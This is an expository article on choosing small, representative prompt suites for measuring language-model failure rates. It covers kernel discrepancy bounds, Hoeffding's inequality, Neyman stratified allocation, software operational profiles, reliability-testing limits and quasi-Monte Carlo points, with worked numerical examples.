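# Building small evaluation suites that represent a deployment distribution

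## What it means for a small suite to represent a deployment

Developers of language models test each new model before release by running it on a set of prompts, judging each response as acceptable or a failure, and reporting the share of failures. A developer with earlier models in use may hold millions of logged prompts, but careful judgement is slow and costly, and the budget may cover only a thousand. The developer then needs a thousand prompts on which the measured failure rate is close to the rate the model will have in use.

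Researchers have long studied versions of this problem. Survey statisticians choose a few thousand households to represent a country, and numerical analysts choose a few points at which to evaluate a function whose average they need. Machine-learning researchers look for a coreset, a small and possibly weighted subset whose averages approximate those of the full set. The simplest solution is to draw prompts at random, which requires almost no assumptions. A more elaborate method is worthwhile only if it gives a smaller error for the same number of prompts, and its guarantee usually depends on an assumption about where failures occur.

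### Prompts, failures and rates

The deployment distribution is the probability distribution of the prompts a model will receive in use. Nobody can observe it directly, since most of those prompts do not exist yet. The developer instead has a pool, the large set of logged or collected prompts to choose from. The suite is the small set of prompts, possibly weighted, on which the developer tests the model.

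Language models usually generate text with some randomness, so the same prompt can produce a good answer on one run and a bad one on another. The failure function f(x) is therefore the probability that the model's response to prompt x counts as a failure. A failure rate is the average of f over a stated distribution of prompts, so a model has separate failure rates for the deployment distribution, the pool and the suite.

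It is easy to confuse the failure rate per prompt with the failure rate per response. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, takes an example from Anthropic's published description of its older model Claude 2. Anthropic tested 328 prompts, sampled five responses to each, and reported that four prompts had produced a response more harmful than a fixed refusal. Those four prompts could account for four to twenty bad responses out of 1,640, a failure rate between 0.24% and 1.2%. The published count therefore doesn't determine the rate per response, which is the one that matters for a deployment because users receive responses.

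An invented example will serve to show the sizes involved. Suppose that a pool contains three groups of prompts, in these proportions:

| Group | Share of pool | Failure rate | Prompts expected in a random 1,000 | Failures expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday prompts | 90% | 0.1% | 900 | 0.9 |
| Advice prompts | 9% | 2% | 90 | 1.8 |
| Dangerous-topic prompts | 1% | 20% | 10 | 2.0 |
| Whole pool | 100% | 0.47% | 1,000 | 4.7 |

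The smallest group contributes the most failures. A suite drawn uniformly at random from the pool will usually contain about ten prompts from that group, but sometimes five or fifteen.

If a suite is a random subset of n prompts with one response to each, the standard error of its measured failure rate (the typical distance from the pool's rate) is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the pool's failure rate. With p = 0.0047 and n = 1,000, this is about 0.22 percentage points, nearly half of the rate itself. About 15% of such subsets would contain two failures or fewer, and about 10% would contain eight or more, so two equally careful developers could report 0.2% and 0.8% for the same model. Testing each model on 1,000 prompts also couldn't reliably distinguish this model from a successor that failed half as often, because the 0.235-point difference between their rates is smaller than the standard error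 of the measured difference. Dividing the pool into non-overlapping groups, called strata, and sampling each separately can narrow the spread.

### Three sources of error

The developer wants the true failure rate over the deployment distribution and reports a graded rate on the suite. Let g be the failure function as the grader applies it, whether the grader is a person or another model, and let f be the failure function under the standard the developer actually intends. Write S(g), P(g) and D(g) for the averages of g over the suite, the pool and the deployment distribution. Then the whole error splits exactly:

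S(g) − D(f) = [S(g) − P(g)] + [P(g) − D(g)] + [D(g) − D(f)]

Coreset methods address only the gap between suite and pool, S(g) − P(g). *Are We Testing Too Much?* (Ling, Lin and colleagues, 2026) surveys 119 papers on shrinking language-model tests and formalizes their common aim as finding a partial evaluation that uses fewer resources and whose result differs from that of the full evaluation by at most some ε. This definition measures error against the full evaluation, so if the full evaluation is a poor guide to performance in use, a subset that reproduces its result exactly will be an equally poor guide.

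S(g) is an average of probabilities, but the developer sees only sampled responses. With one response per prompt, the number of failures varies from run to run even if the suite's average of g exactly equals the pool's. The developer can reduce this variation by sampling more responses, but cannot remove it by choosing better prompts.

The gap between pool and deployment, P(g) − D(g), arises because the pool describes past traffic or traffic that never occurred. In the invented example, if dangerous-topic prompts grow from 1% to 2% of traffic and everyday prompts shrink to 89%, the failure rate rises to 0.67%. A suite that matched the old pool perfectly would miss the whole rise. Kaur shows that the gap has no useful limit without some assumption linking the two distributions. Failures can be concentrated in a region that is almost absent from the test distribution but makes up nearly all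 of the deployment, and a clean test result would not rule this out.

Kaur also compared AdvBench and HarmBench, two public collections of harmful requests, with LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. Prompts within the benchmarks had an average similarity of about 0.18 to 0.19 to each other, but only about 0.055 to 0.057 to a sample of 9,089 real queries. This shows that the two benchmarks do not represent ordinary traffic. As Kaur points out, the comparison does not show how similar they are to real attacks, which are also part of a deployment. A developer who logs actual traffic starts from a much better position, though the traffic can still change between logging and release.

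The difference D(g) − D(f) comes from grader mistakes. Suppose the grader in the invented example catches every real failure but also flags 0.5% of acceptable responses. The reported rate is then about 0.97%, double the true one, and it would stay there even if the developer tested the entire pool. When failures are rare, false alarms can outnumber them even if the grader flags only a small share of acceptable responses. Ling and colleagues therefore advise using the same judges, prompts and generation settings for the full and the reduced evaluation, and assessing any change of protocol separately from the reduction. Kaur adds that a scoring rule defines the event it counts, so a stricter judge can raise a category's failure rate even if the model stays the same.

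### Similarity, smoothness and discrepancy

To choose a suite that resembles its pool, a developer needs a way to compare prompts. Developers usually represent each prompt as an embedding, a vector of hundreds of numbers, and compute the distances between these vectors. Two requests for recipes, for example, would usually be closer to each other than to a question about tax.

A kernel turns positions on the map into similarity scores. A common choice, the squared-exponential kernel, scores two embedded prompts x and x′ as

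k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖² / γ²)

The score is 1 for identical points and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The bandwidth γ sets how far apart two points can be and still count as similar. A similarity score k is a valid kernel only if, for any set of prompts x₁, …, xₙ and any weights c₁, …, cₙ, positive or negative, the sum of cᵢcⱼk(xᵢ, xⱼ) over all pairs is not negative. This condition lets us treat similarities as inner products, and so define lengths of functions and distances between them.

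Each kernel has its own class of functions, called its reproducing kernel Hilbert space. This class contains weighted sums of bumps k(·, xᵢ), one for each of finitely many points xᵢ, and the limits of such sums. The kernel norm of a finite sum is the square root of the double sum above. According to *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (2025), a monograph on these methods, the norm captures both the magnitude of a function and its lack of smoothness. The norm of the failure function is large when the probability of failure is high or changes sharply across the map.

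Two prompts are enough to show the effect of steepness. If their similarity is 0.99, the smallest possible norm for a function equal to 1 at both is about 1.0. The smallest norm rises to about 7.1 if the function must equal 1 at one prompt and 0 at the other, as when a model complies with a request in one wording and refuses it in a nearly identical one. For two prompts with similarity 0.1, the same contrast requires a norm of only about 1.0, because the function can change more gradually between them.

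A discrepancy measures how far the suite's distribution is from a target distribution, here the pool. The maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, is the largest error the suite makes in estimating the pool average of any function with kernel norm at most one. *A Kernel Two-Sample Test* (Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues, 2012) develops it as a test of whether two samples come from different distributions. *A Kernel Method for the Two-Sample Problem* (2008) describes the idea as finding a smooth function that is large on the points of one sample and as negative as possible on those of the other. If the suite has too few tax questions, a smooth function that is large on tax questions and small elsewhere will have a lower average on the suite than on the pool.

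Nobody has to search through the functions one by one. Huszár and Duvenaud (2012), in *Optimally-Weighted Herding is Bayesian Quadrature*, set out a formula that needs only kernel values:

MMD² = A − 2B + C

Here A is the average similarity between two prompts from the pool, B between one prompt from the pool and one from the suite, and C between two prompts from the suite. A suite has a low discrepancy if its prompts are similar to much of the pool, which raises B, without being too similar to each other, which would raise C. Because the formula doesn't use model responses, a developer can compute the discrepancy of a proposed suite before running the model, and can compare thousands of proposals with little compute.

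What a small MMD means depends heavily on the kernel. With a linear kernel, MMD compares only the average positions of the suite and the pool, so a suite drawn from two opposite edges of the embedding space can match a pool that sits in the middle. Squared-exponential kernels avoid this because their MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical. Even then, the embedding has to preserve whatever distinguishes a failing prompt from a safe one.

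### Error as roughness times discrepancy

These pieces combine into the bound on which most of the theory rests:

|S(f) − P(f)| ≤ (kernel norm of f) × (MMD between suite and pool)

The bound follows almost directly from the definition of MMD, which is the worst error for functions of norm one. A function with seven times that norm incurs at most seven times that error. The same bound holds for g if the grader's function replaces f. Hickernell (2017), in *The Trio Identity for Quasi-Monte Carlo Error*, derives a more general version that extends older bounds by Koksma and Hlawka and turns the inequality into an equation by adding a third factor. This factor, which Hickernell calls the confounding, is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how well the suite's gaps line up with the shape of the function. Hickernell's roughness term subtracts a typical value from the function, so a constant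 failure probability contributes no error if the suite's weights sum to one.

The invented example can be worked out by hand with a crude kernel that scores 1 for two prompts in the same group and 0 otherwise. If all prompts within a group fail equally often, the norm of the failure function is √(0.001² + 0.02² + 0.2²), or about 0.201. A suite with 910 everyday prompts, 85 advice prompts and 5 dangerous-topic prompts has shares that differ from the deployment's by 0.01, 0.005 and 0.005, which gives an MMD of about 0.0122. The bound on the error is the product of the norm and the MMD, about 0.25 percentage points. The actual error is 0.11 points, since the suite's average failure probability is 0.36% instead of 0.47%, so the confounding has a magnitude of about 0.44.

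That suite is no worse than a typical random one. For n independent random draws, Hickernell gives the expected squared discrepancy as the average similarity of a prompt to itself minus the average similarity of two random prompts, all divided by n. For the crude kernel and n = 1,000, the typical MMD is 0.0135. Quadrupling the suite would only halve it. Methods that aim to beat random subsets try to make the discrepancy fall faster than this as the suite grows.

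The norm of a real failure function is unknown, and computing it would require the failure probabilities across the pool, which the developer is trying to avoid measuring. But a few tests can show that the norm is large. If two near-identical prompts have a similarity of 0.99, and one always fails while the other never does, the norm is at least 7.1. With an MMD of 0.01, the bound would then allow an error of at least 7 percentage points around a rate of 0.47%. To bring the bound down to 0.1 points, the suite would need an MMD of about 0.00014 or less.

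The smoothness assumption is also stronger than it looks. *Convergence guarantees for kernel-based quadrature rules in misspecified settings* (2016) describes the degree of smoothness as something the user specifies, so it is an assumption rather than a finding about the model. The squared-exponential kernel admits only infinitely differentiable functions. The Matérn family allows rougher functions through a parameter α, but still requires α + d/2 derivatives, where d is the dimension of the embedding. Sentence embeddings commonly have 384 dimensions, so even α = 1 requires square-integrable derivatives up to order 193.

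A failure function that jumps where refusal flips to compliance falls outside such a class. On a finite pool with distinct embeddings, some member of the squared-exponential class will still match it at every logged prompt, but that member's norm may be very large. If the failure function lies outside the class altogether, the worst-case error may be unrelated to the actual error, as *Bayesian Quadrature* (2026) also notes. The suite may still give an accurate answer, but the theorem offers no reason to expect one.

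The 2025 monograph shows that MMD also equals the root-mean-square error for a function drawn at random from a Gaussian process with the same kernel, a probability model in which nearby points tend to have similar values. A developer who finds the worst case too pessimistic can therefore treat MMD as an average case. Doing so replaces an assumption about the norm of the failure function with one about how such functions are distributed, which is hardly easier to check.

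### Two meanings of "provably"

Either of two different guarantees can support a claim that a suite provably represents its pool. The first applies to the random draw of the suite and requires no smoothness assumption. The second applies to a fixed suite and holds for every failure function in a class of smooth functions.

The guarantee over the draw comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963 in *Probability Inequalities for sums of Bounded Random Variables* (reprinted in 1994). For n outcomes between 0 and 1 from a random subset, the probability that the measured rate misses the pool's rate by ε or more is at most

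2 · exp(−2nε²)

*Concentration inequalities for sampling without replacement* (Bardenet and Maillard, 2013) restates the one-sided form of the inequality for this case, where the developer draws prompts from a finite pool without repeats. The inequality uses no embedding or kernel, and it holds whether failures are clustered or scattered.

With n = 1,000 and 95% confidence, ε is 4.3 percentage points. That is about nine times the failure rate in the invented example, and reducing the margin to the failure rate itself would take about 83,500 prompts. The inequality is this loose because it must also hold for a failure rate of 50%, where outcomes vary most. Bernstein's inequality, which Bardenet and Maillard also treat, accounts for the variance of the outcomes. For the invented pool, it gives a margin of about 0.72 points if the variance is known, and they also derive a version for when it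 is unknown. Drawing a thousand prompts from one million or from a hundred million gives practically the same margin, because the correction for a finite pool matters only when the suite is a sizeable fraction of the pool.

Hoeffding's inequality gives a guarantee about the sampling procedure, not about any particular subset. A sound draw can produce an unlucky subset with no dangerous-topic prompts, and the 95% confidence level already allows for this. If a developer inspects the subset, dislikes it and draws again, the theorem's conditions no longer hold.

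The kernel bound above gives the guarantee for a fixed suite. If the failure function has norm at most B, the suite's average failure probability is certain to differ from the pool's by at most B times the MMD between the suite and the pool. The guarantee therefore depends on B, which the developer has to assume.

The two guarantees also behave differently when a developer reuses a suite. Hoeffding's inequality covers one failure function, fixed before the suite is drawn. If a developer tests twenty models on the same random subset and wants 95% confidence that all twenty measurements fall within the margin, the simplest correction widens the margin from 4.3 to 5.8 points. If engineers look at the failures and adjust the next model to remove them, its failure function depends on the draw and the inequality no longer applies to it. The kernel bound holds for every function of norm at most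 B, including those of future models. But adjusting a model to pass particular prompts tends to make its results differ between similar prompts, which makes the norm large.

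## Stratified sampling and usage-based testing, 1934 to the 1990s

Survey statisticians of the 1920s could build a representative sample by drawing people at random or by purposive selection, choosing whole districts whose averages on known quantities matched those of the country. Purposive selection resembled later coreset methods in that statisticians matched the sample to the population on known quantities and hoped the two would also agree on other quantities.

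The Italian statisticians Gini and Galvani wanted to keep a sample of about 15% of the original household sheets from the 1921 census, which were due for destruction. They chose 29 of Italy's 214 districts so that the sample's averages for seven quantities matched the national averages. Averages for other quantities often matched poorly, and the spread of values matched even worse, including for the seven quantities used to choose the districts.

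Neyman (1934), in *On the Two Different Aspects of the Representative Method*, explained that matching a sample's averages to the population's gives the right answer if the quantity of interest varies linearly with the matched variables. He plotted income against birth rate for the Italian districts and found that the relationship was far from linear. A developer who picks prompts so that their average embedding matches the pool's is likewise assuming that the failure function is linear in the embedding.

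Neyman reserved the word "representative" for methods that give a valid margin of error regardless of the population's unknown properties. Stratified random sampling meets this standard, but purposive selection does not, because its accuracy depends on hypotheses that only an extensive enquiry could check.

### The estimator and its variance

The developer first divides the pool into strata, where stratum h holds a share W_h of the prompts. From each stratum the developer draws n_h prompts at random, tests them, and records the share p̂_h that fail. The estimated failure rate is

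p̂ = Σ W_h p̂_h

Averaged over repeated draws, this equals the pool's failure rate for any choice of the n_h, as long as every stratum gets at least one prompt. Each tested prompt has a weight of W_h/n_h, which is inversely proportional to its chance of selection, so a prompt with a tenth of another's chance counts ten times as much.

The same principle works without strata. If input i has probability πᵢ of selection at each draw, the developer can estimate the pool's failure rate by dividing each drawn input's outcome zᵢ (1 for a failure, 0 otherwise) by πᵢ, adding up the results for the n draws, and dividing the sum by n times the pool size. *DeepSample* (Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo, 2024) uses this formula, the Hansen–Hurwitz estimator, to test neural networks, with probabilities based on signals such as a classifier's confidence.

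Because the draws in different strata are independent, the variance of the stratified estimate is

Var(p̂) = Σ W_h² S_h² / n_h

With one response per prompt, S_h² = p_h(1 − p_h), where p_h is the stratum's true failure rate. Neyman's formula also includes a correction for sampling without replacement, which is negligible when a stratum holds thousands of times more prompts than the suite.

Under proportional allocation each stratum gets its share of the suite, n_h = nW_h, and the variance becomes Σ W_h S_h² / n. The law of total variance shows how much this saves compared with a random subset, whose variance is p(1 − p)/n:

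p(1 − p) = Σ W_h S_h² + Σ W_h (p_h − p)²

The last term measures how much the strata differ in failure rate, and proportional allocation removes only that term. In the invented pool from the previous section, p(1 − p) is 0.00468, and differences between the three groups account for only 0.00041 of it. With 1,000 prompts, the standard error falls from 0.216 to 0.206 percentage points.

Better strata of the same kind would not change this result much. Proportional allocation can reduce the variance by a fraction no larger than the worst stratum's failure rate. If no stratum fails more than 20% of the time, the variance falls by at most 20% and the standard error by at most about 11%. Even among dangerous-topic prompts, four out of five pass, so knowing a prompt's stratum still leaves its outcome very uncertain.

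### Neyman's allocation

Proportional allocation is only one way to divide the suite. To find the best one, Neyman rearranged the variance so that a single term depended on the allocation. Without the finite-pool correction, and with A = Σ W_h S_h, the rearrangement is

Var(p̂) = A²/n + Σ n_h (W_h S_h/n_h − A/n)²

The sum on the right can't be negative, and it is zero exactly when each n_h is proportional to W_h S_h. A stratum should therefore get more prompts if it is large or its outcomes vary a lot. When failures are rare, S_h is close to the square root of the failure rate, so a stratum with a hundred times the failure rate of another should get about ten times as many tests per logged prompt.

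For the invented pool, the products W_h S_h are 0.0284, 0.0126 and 0.0040, so the best allocation is 631 everyday, 280 advice and 89 dangerous-topic prompts. This gives a standard error of 0.142 points. A random subset would need about 2,300 prompts to match that, while the proportional suite is only as precise as about 1,100 random prompts.

| How the suite is divided | Everyday | Advice | Dangerous-topic | Standard error (points) |
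|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random subset | about 900 | about 90 | about 10 | 0.216 |
| Proportional | 900 | 90 | 10 | 0.206 |
| Equal | 333 | 333 | 334 | 0.172 |
| Neyman, correct rates | 631 | 280 | 89 | 0.142 |
| Neyman, everyday rate assumed ten times too low | 352 | 492 | 156 | 0.165 |
| Neyman, everyday rate assumed ten times too high | 843 | 119 | 38 | 0.165 |
| Neyman, everyday rate assumed to be 4 in a million | 100 | 683 | 217 | 0.290 |

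Even an equal split among the groups does better than the suite that copies the deployment's proportions. For rare yes-or-no failures, over-sampling the failure-prone groups helps much more than copying the proportions, which helps only a little.

The gain depends on weighting the results. The Neyman suite should produce about 24 failures, compared with 4.7 in a random subset, so a developer who divided failures by prompts would report a failure rate of 2.4%, five times the true rate. With the correct weights, a failure on a dangerous-topic prompt adds 0.011 percentage points to the estimate, and a failure on an everyday prompt adds 0.143.

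In about 53% of draws, none of the 631 everyday prompts will fail, which is a weakness of the design. A developer who then estimates the standard error from the observed rates will calculate zero variance for the everyday stratum, although it contributes 63% of the true variance. The calculated standard error would be about 0.09 points instead of 0.14.

### Wrong rates and wrong shares

Neyman's allocation requires the failure rates that the developer is trying to measure, so the developer has to guess them. A wrong guess makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, since the weights depend only on the strata's shares and the number of prompts drawn. Moderate errors reduce precision only slightly. A tenfold error in the everyday rate, in either direction, still gives a standard error of 0.165 points.

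If the developer badly underestimates how often everyday prompts fail and gives them only 100 places, the standard error rises to 0.290 points, well above that of a random subset. The same can happen when a new model is worse than the old one on prompts where the developer didn't expect it to be. The 631–280–89 split loses its advantage over the proportional one once the everyday failure rate passes about 0.7%, seven times the assumed value.

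Neyman warned that a wrong adjustment can do worse than proportional sampling, and he recommended proportional sampling when nobody knows in advance how the sample will be used. This is often the case for evaluation suites. If the developer reuses the Neyman suite to measure needless refusals, which occur on 3% of prompts in every group, the standard error is 0.62 points, compared with 0.54 for a random subset.

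For a survey of Polish workers, Neyman's colleagues first measured the variability within strata on 235 small districts, then drew a main sample of 1,621. A pilot of this kind is less informative when failures are rare. In the invented example, a pilot of 100 everyday prompts would show no failures 90% of the time, and a developer who therefore estimated the failure rate as zero would give the largest stratum no tests. After a pilot of that size with no failures, it is safer to assume a rate such as 1%, which is the tenfold overestimate in the table.

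Errors in the shares are more serious because they bias the estimate. If dangerous-topic prompts make up 1% of traffic, but the developer believes they make up 0.5% and counts the other 0.5% as everyday prompts, the estimate will centre on 0.37% instead of 0.47%. Testing more prompts won't correct this bias.

If the developer estimates the shares from a random sample of logged prompts, the error in those shares shrinks as the sample grows. Sorting 1,000 prompts into groups by hand raises the standard error from 0.142 to about 0.157 points, and sorting 10,000 raises it only to 0.144. A program that classifies the whole pool removes the error in the shares, even if its labels are wrong, because the strata are whatever groups the program produces. Mistakes still make the strata less useful. If the program puts a fifth of the dangerous-topic prompts among the everyday ones, the best achievable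 standard error rises to 0.158 points.

Shares can also change after the developer has built the suite. If the share of dangerous-topic prompts doubles, as in the previous section's example, the developer can put the new shares into the formula without running the model again, provided that the failure rates within the groups have stayed the same. The standard error is then 0.16 points for the over-sampled suite and 0.30 for the proportional suite, which has only ten dangerous-topic prompts.

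Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, propose a similar weighting for published benchmarks. They multiply the share of a category's requests that a model does not refuse by the category's share of real traffic. They apply this to Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, with traffic shares from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. Two of their four results don't follow from their formula. The formula gives about 0.15% of all queries for violence and extremism and 0.90% for sexual content, but their table has 1.15% and 0.12%, which reverses the order of the two categories.

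Even with correct arithmetic, the method would still be flawed, because Neyman's estimator requires a random draw within each stratum and benchmark authors do not draw their prompts at random from what users type. A model may refuse 95% of a benchmark's hateful requests but a quite different share of those it receives from users.

### The operational profile

Software testers have a similar problem, since a program usually has far more possible inputs than anyone can run. In *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering*, Musa (1993) proposed allocating tests according to an operational profile, a quantitative description of how people will use the system. Musa argued that if a deadline cuts testing short, the most-used operations will have received the most testing, and the software will be as reliable as practically achievable in the time available.

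Musa later gave a worked example in StickyMinds' *More Reliable Software Faster and Cheaper*. An AT&T service forwarded telephone calls and faxes to numbers its subscribers had entered. The testers listed the system's operations with their probabilities of use and divided 500 test cases in proportion. Processing a fax call made up 17% of use, so it received 85 test cases.

In Neyman's terms, this is proportional allocation, with operations as strata. Musa was trying to remove faults as well as measure them, and the rule makes sense for removing them because a fault in a popular operation affects many users. But the claim that it makes the software as reliable as possible holds only if operations are about equally prone to failure. In the invented pool, dangerous-topic prompts cause 43% of all failures and would receive 1% of the tests. Guerriero and colleagues make the related objection that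 if a neural network is already accurate, a tester who imitates its usage mostly labels inputs that it handles correctly.

Musa's procedure also departs from actual usage in two ways. Within an operation, testers choose among the kinds of input with equal probability, however often each kind occurs in practice. They also give critical operations a larger share of tests than their share of use. Both may help find faults, but without reweighting, the share of tests that fail is no longer an estimate of the failure rate in use.

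Some practitioners doubted that they could determine the probabilities. Musa replied that business plans, earlier releases and field data usually contain them, and that even a profile with errors is far better than none. That may be right for deciding where to test, but it is less convincing for a reported failure rate, because wrong probabilities bias it. *Application of Software Reliability Modeling to Product Quality and Test Process* (1990) describes testing a large industrial system whose reliability in a user trial differed from what was expected, and attributes the gap to differences in operational profile. Wohlin, in *Re-Certification of Software Reliability without Re-Testing*, addresses drift, which arises when developers add services or users change their behaviour.

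The best-known results come from AT&T's Definity telephone exchange. According to Musa, after the company adopted the full set of reliability practices, customers reported a tenth as many problems and system testing took half as long. These results are weak evidence for the allocation rule because they compare two releases of one product, and the profile was only part of what changed between them.

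Hamlet and Taylor (1988), in *Partition testing does not inspire confidence*, questioned whether dividing up the inputs helped at all. They found that it beat random testing only when testers based the groups narrowly on expected faults and had a good chance of seeing a failure. The strata calculation above similarly suggests that grouping prompts by language or length will achieve little if the model fails equally often in every group, but can help a lot if a small group has a high failure rate.

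### How much reliability a test can establish

Usage-based testing can produce a valid estimate and still fall far short of a safety requirement. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, examined requirements such as fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour for critical systems on civil aircraft. Such a strict limit is understandable, because even at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a one-in-ten chance of such a failure over 30 years.

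They assumed that failures occur at a constant but unknown rate, and asked what an engineer should believe after t₀ hours of realistic testing without one. For an engineer who starts with no relevant knowledge, the probability of surviving another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A system that runs through a test without failing therefore has even odds of running equally long afterwards without failing. Even odds of surviving 10⁹ hours would require 10⁹ hours of failure-free testing, or about 114,000 years on a single machine. Similarly, a developer who sees no failures in 1,000 prompts has even odds of seeing none in the next 1,000, which a popular service may receive within seconds.

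Finding and fixing faults doesn't close the gap, because the faults that cause frequent failures tend to be found first. In Littlewood and Strigini's data from a military-style command and control system, total testing time after 40 failures was 22 times the estimated mean time to the next failure. After 130 failures it was about 70 times, so each further gain in reliability took proportionally more testing.

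Before testing a system, engineers already know how the team built it, what the team's earlier products were like and perhaps what it has proved about the design. Littlewood and Strigini accept that such evidence counts, but argue that it is rarely strong enough. If a team's method has met its target on all of n earlier projects, their formula gives a chance of (n + 1)/(n + 2) that it will do so on the next one. After ten successes, that leaves a one-in-twelve chance of missing the target. An engineer who can test for only 1,000 hours, and wants even odds that the system will survive a million, must have believed in essentially those odds before testing began.

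Very reliable software exists. American telephone switches reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. But the evidence came from years of operation on many machines, and Littlewood and Strigini were asking what anyone could know beforehand. In *Rigorously Assessing Software Reliability and Safety*, Strigini and Fenton (1996) still considered it impossible to soundly demonstrate very high reliability before operation.

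Engineers in other fields can often avoid the problem by testing a product under harsher conditions than it will meet in use. A beam that holds twice the expected load will very probably hold the expected one. Littlewood and Strigini argue that this reasoning depends on continuity, which software lacks because its failures come from particular combinations of events and a small change in input can produce a completely different output. The objection applies equally to the smoothness assumption behind the kernel bound, but not to stratified sampling, which relies only on the random draw within each stratum.

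Regulators responded to the limit in different ways. Guidelines for certifying aircraft software relied on good practice and set no numerical target for software errors, on the grounds that no available method could verify one with enough confidence. The British nuclear industry's guidelines didn't allow designers to assume a failure probability lower than 10⁻⁴ per demand for safety-critical software, so a plant that needed more protection had to get it from separate safety systems.

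## Quasi-Monte Carlo points, from numerical integration to prompts

A stratified suite matches the pool over one division into groups and leaves the rest to chance. Quasi-Monte Carlo methods match a sample to its target over many overlapping divisions at once. Numerical analysts developed them to estimate the average of a function over the unit cube, the set of points whose coordinates all lie between 0 and 1. Plain Monte Carlo, the usual alternative, evaluates the function at random points, which form clumps and leave gaps. A regular grid avoids both but soon becomes too large as dimensions are added, since even two values per coordinate require 1,024 points in ten dimensions. Quasi-Monte Carlo methods use formulas to spread a modest number of points evenly.

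### Star discrepancy and the Koksma–Hlawka inequality

The star discrepancy D* measures how evenly points are spread. It is the largest difference, over all boxes with one corner at the origin, between a box's volume and the share of points inside it. For the points 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 on the line from 0 to 1, an interval from 0 to just past 0.75 contains all four points but covers only about three quarters of the line, so D* is 0.25.

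The Hardy–Krause variation V(f) measures how much a function changes. In one dimension it is the total rise and fall, so a failure probability that climbs from 0 to 0.2 and returns to 0 has a variation of 0.4. For a smooth function of two coordinates it is

V(f) = ∫∫ |∂²f/∂x∂y| dx dy + ∫ |∂f/∂x (x, 1)| dx + ∫ |∂f/∂y (1, y)| dy

The double integral is large if the effect of one coordinate depends strongly on the other. In d dimensions there are 2ᵈ − 1 such terms, one for every non-empty group of coordinates.

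The Koksma–Hlawka inequality combines the two quantities:

|average over the points − average over the cube| ≤ V(f) × D*

This has the same form as the kernel bound, with V(f) in place of the kernel norm and D* in place of the MMD. *Randomized quasi-Monte Carlo integration* (Owen, 2026) explains why the bound can't serve as a margin of error. The variation V(f) is usually far harder to compute than the average, and the best known method for computing D* takes on the order of n^(d/2 + 1) steps for n points in d dimensions, or about 10¹⁸ for a thousand points in ten dimensions.

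### Van der Corput and Sobol' points

The simplest construction, the van der Corput sequence, works in one dimension. To get its points, we write the numbers 0, 1, 2, … in binary, reverse each number's digits and put them after the binary point. The number 6 is 110 in binary, which becomes 0.011, or 0.375 in decimal.

Sobol' points extend the idea to more dimensions. Each coordinate has its own list of direction numbers, and the binary digits of a point's index determine which of them to combine. The combining operation, exclusive or, compares two binary numbers digit by digit and writes 1 wherever they differ. The second coordinate's direction numbers begin 1/2, 3/4, 5/8, or 0.100, 0.110 and 0.101 in binary. Index 3 is 11 in binary, so its second coordinate combines the first two direction numbers, 0.100 and 0.110, which gives 0.010, or 0.25. *Quasi-Random Physics-informed Neural Networks*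 (2025) gives the general recipe, which derives each coordinate's direction numbers from a different polynomial.

| Index | Binary | Reversed | First coordinate | Second coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 000 | 0.000 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 001 | 0.100 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 010 | 0.010 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 011 | 0.110 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 100 | 0.001 | 0.125 | 0.625 |
| 5 | 101 | 0.101 | 0.625 | 0.125 |
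| 6 | 110 | 0.011 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| 7 | 111 | 0.111 | 0.875 | 0.875 |

Each quarter of the square contains one of the first four points. The full set of eight has exactly one point in each of eight vertical strips, each of eight horizontal strips, and each box of a 4 × 2 or 2 × 4 grid. It is therefore a stratified sample for four sets of strata at once.

This balance depends on using the points as designed. Owen warns that 1,000 points can be much worse than 1,024, and even worse than 512, because the construction completes its pattern at powers of two. Skipping points can also upset the balance, so a developer who discards awkward prompts may lose much of the benefit.

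### The classical rate at a thousand points

The first n points of a good infinite sequence have a star discrepancy of at most a constant times (log n)ᵈ/n. For large n, this bound falls much faster than the 1/√n of random sampling. At n = 1,000, ignoring constants, the bound is about 0.048 in two dimensions and about 250,000 in ten, compared with 0.032 for random sampling. Since star discrepancy cannot exceed 1, the ten-dimensional bound gives no guarantee. Fixing n in advance lowers the exponent to d − 1, but the ten-dimensional bound is still about 36,000.

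A larger suite would not help, because the quasi-Monte Carlo rate, (log n)ᵈ/n, starts to fall only once the number of points n is exponential in the dimension d, as *Monte Carlo with Determinantal Point Processes* (2016) notes. In ten dimensions, this rate rises until n reaches about 22,000 and drops below the ordinary Monte Carlo rate of 1/√n only when n is near 10³⁹.

At the size of a realistic suite, the theorem is no reason for a developer to prefer Sobol' points to random ones in more than a few dimensions. Sobol' points may still perform well, because according to Owen, errors as large as these bounds never occur in applications.

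### When many dimensions behave like few

In 1995 Paskov and Traub successfully used quasi-Monte Carlo points on financial valuations with 360 variables, far more than the convergence rate seemed to allow. Caflisch, Morokoff and Owen later studied similar functions and found them nearly additive. In one of them, a sum of single-variable functions accounted for about 99.96% of the variance. The points of a Sobol' set are spread almost perfectly evenly along each coordinate, so they average such a sum very accurately.

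Here, a function has effective dimension r if terms that each involve at most r coordinates together account for 99% of its variance. The 360-variable function therefore had an effective dimension of one.

Rare failures are unlikely to be so simple. Suppose a model fails only when three independent conditions all hold, such as a certain topic, language and phrasing, and each holds for 10% of prompts. The failure rate is then 0.1%. Single conditions account for 2.7% of the variance in failures, pairs for 24%, and the combination of all three for 73%. A suite could match the pool's rate of each condition exactly and still contain no prompt that meets all three.

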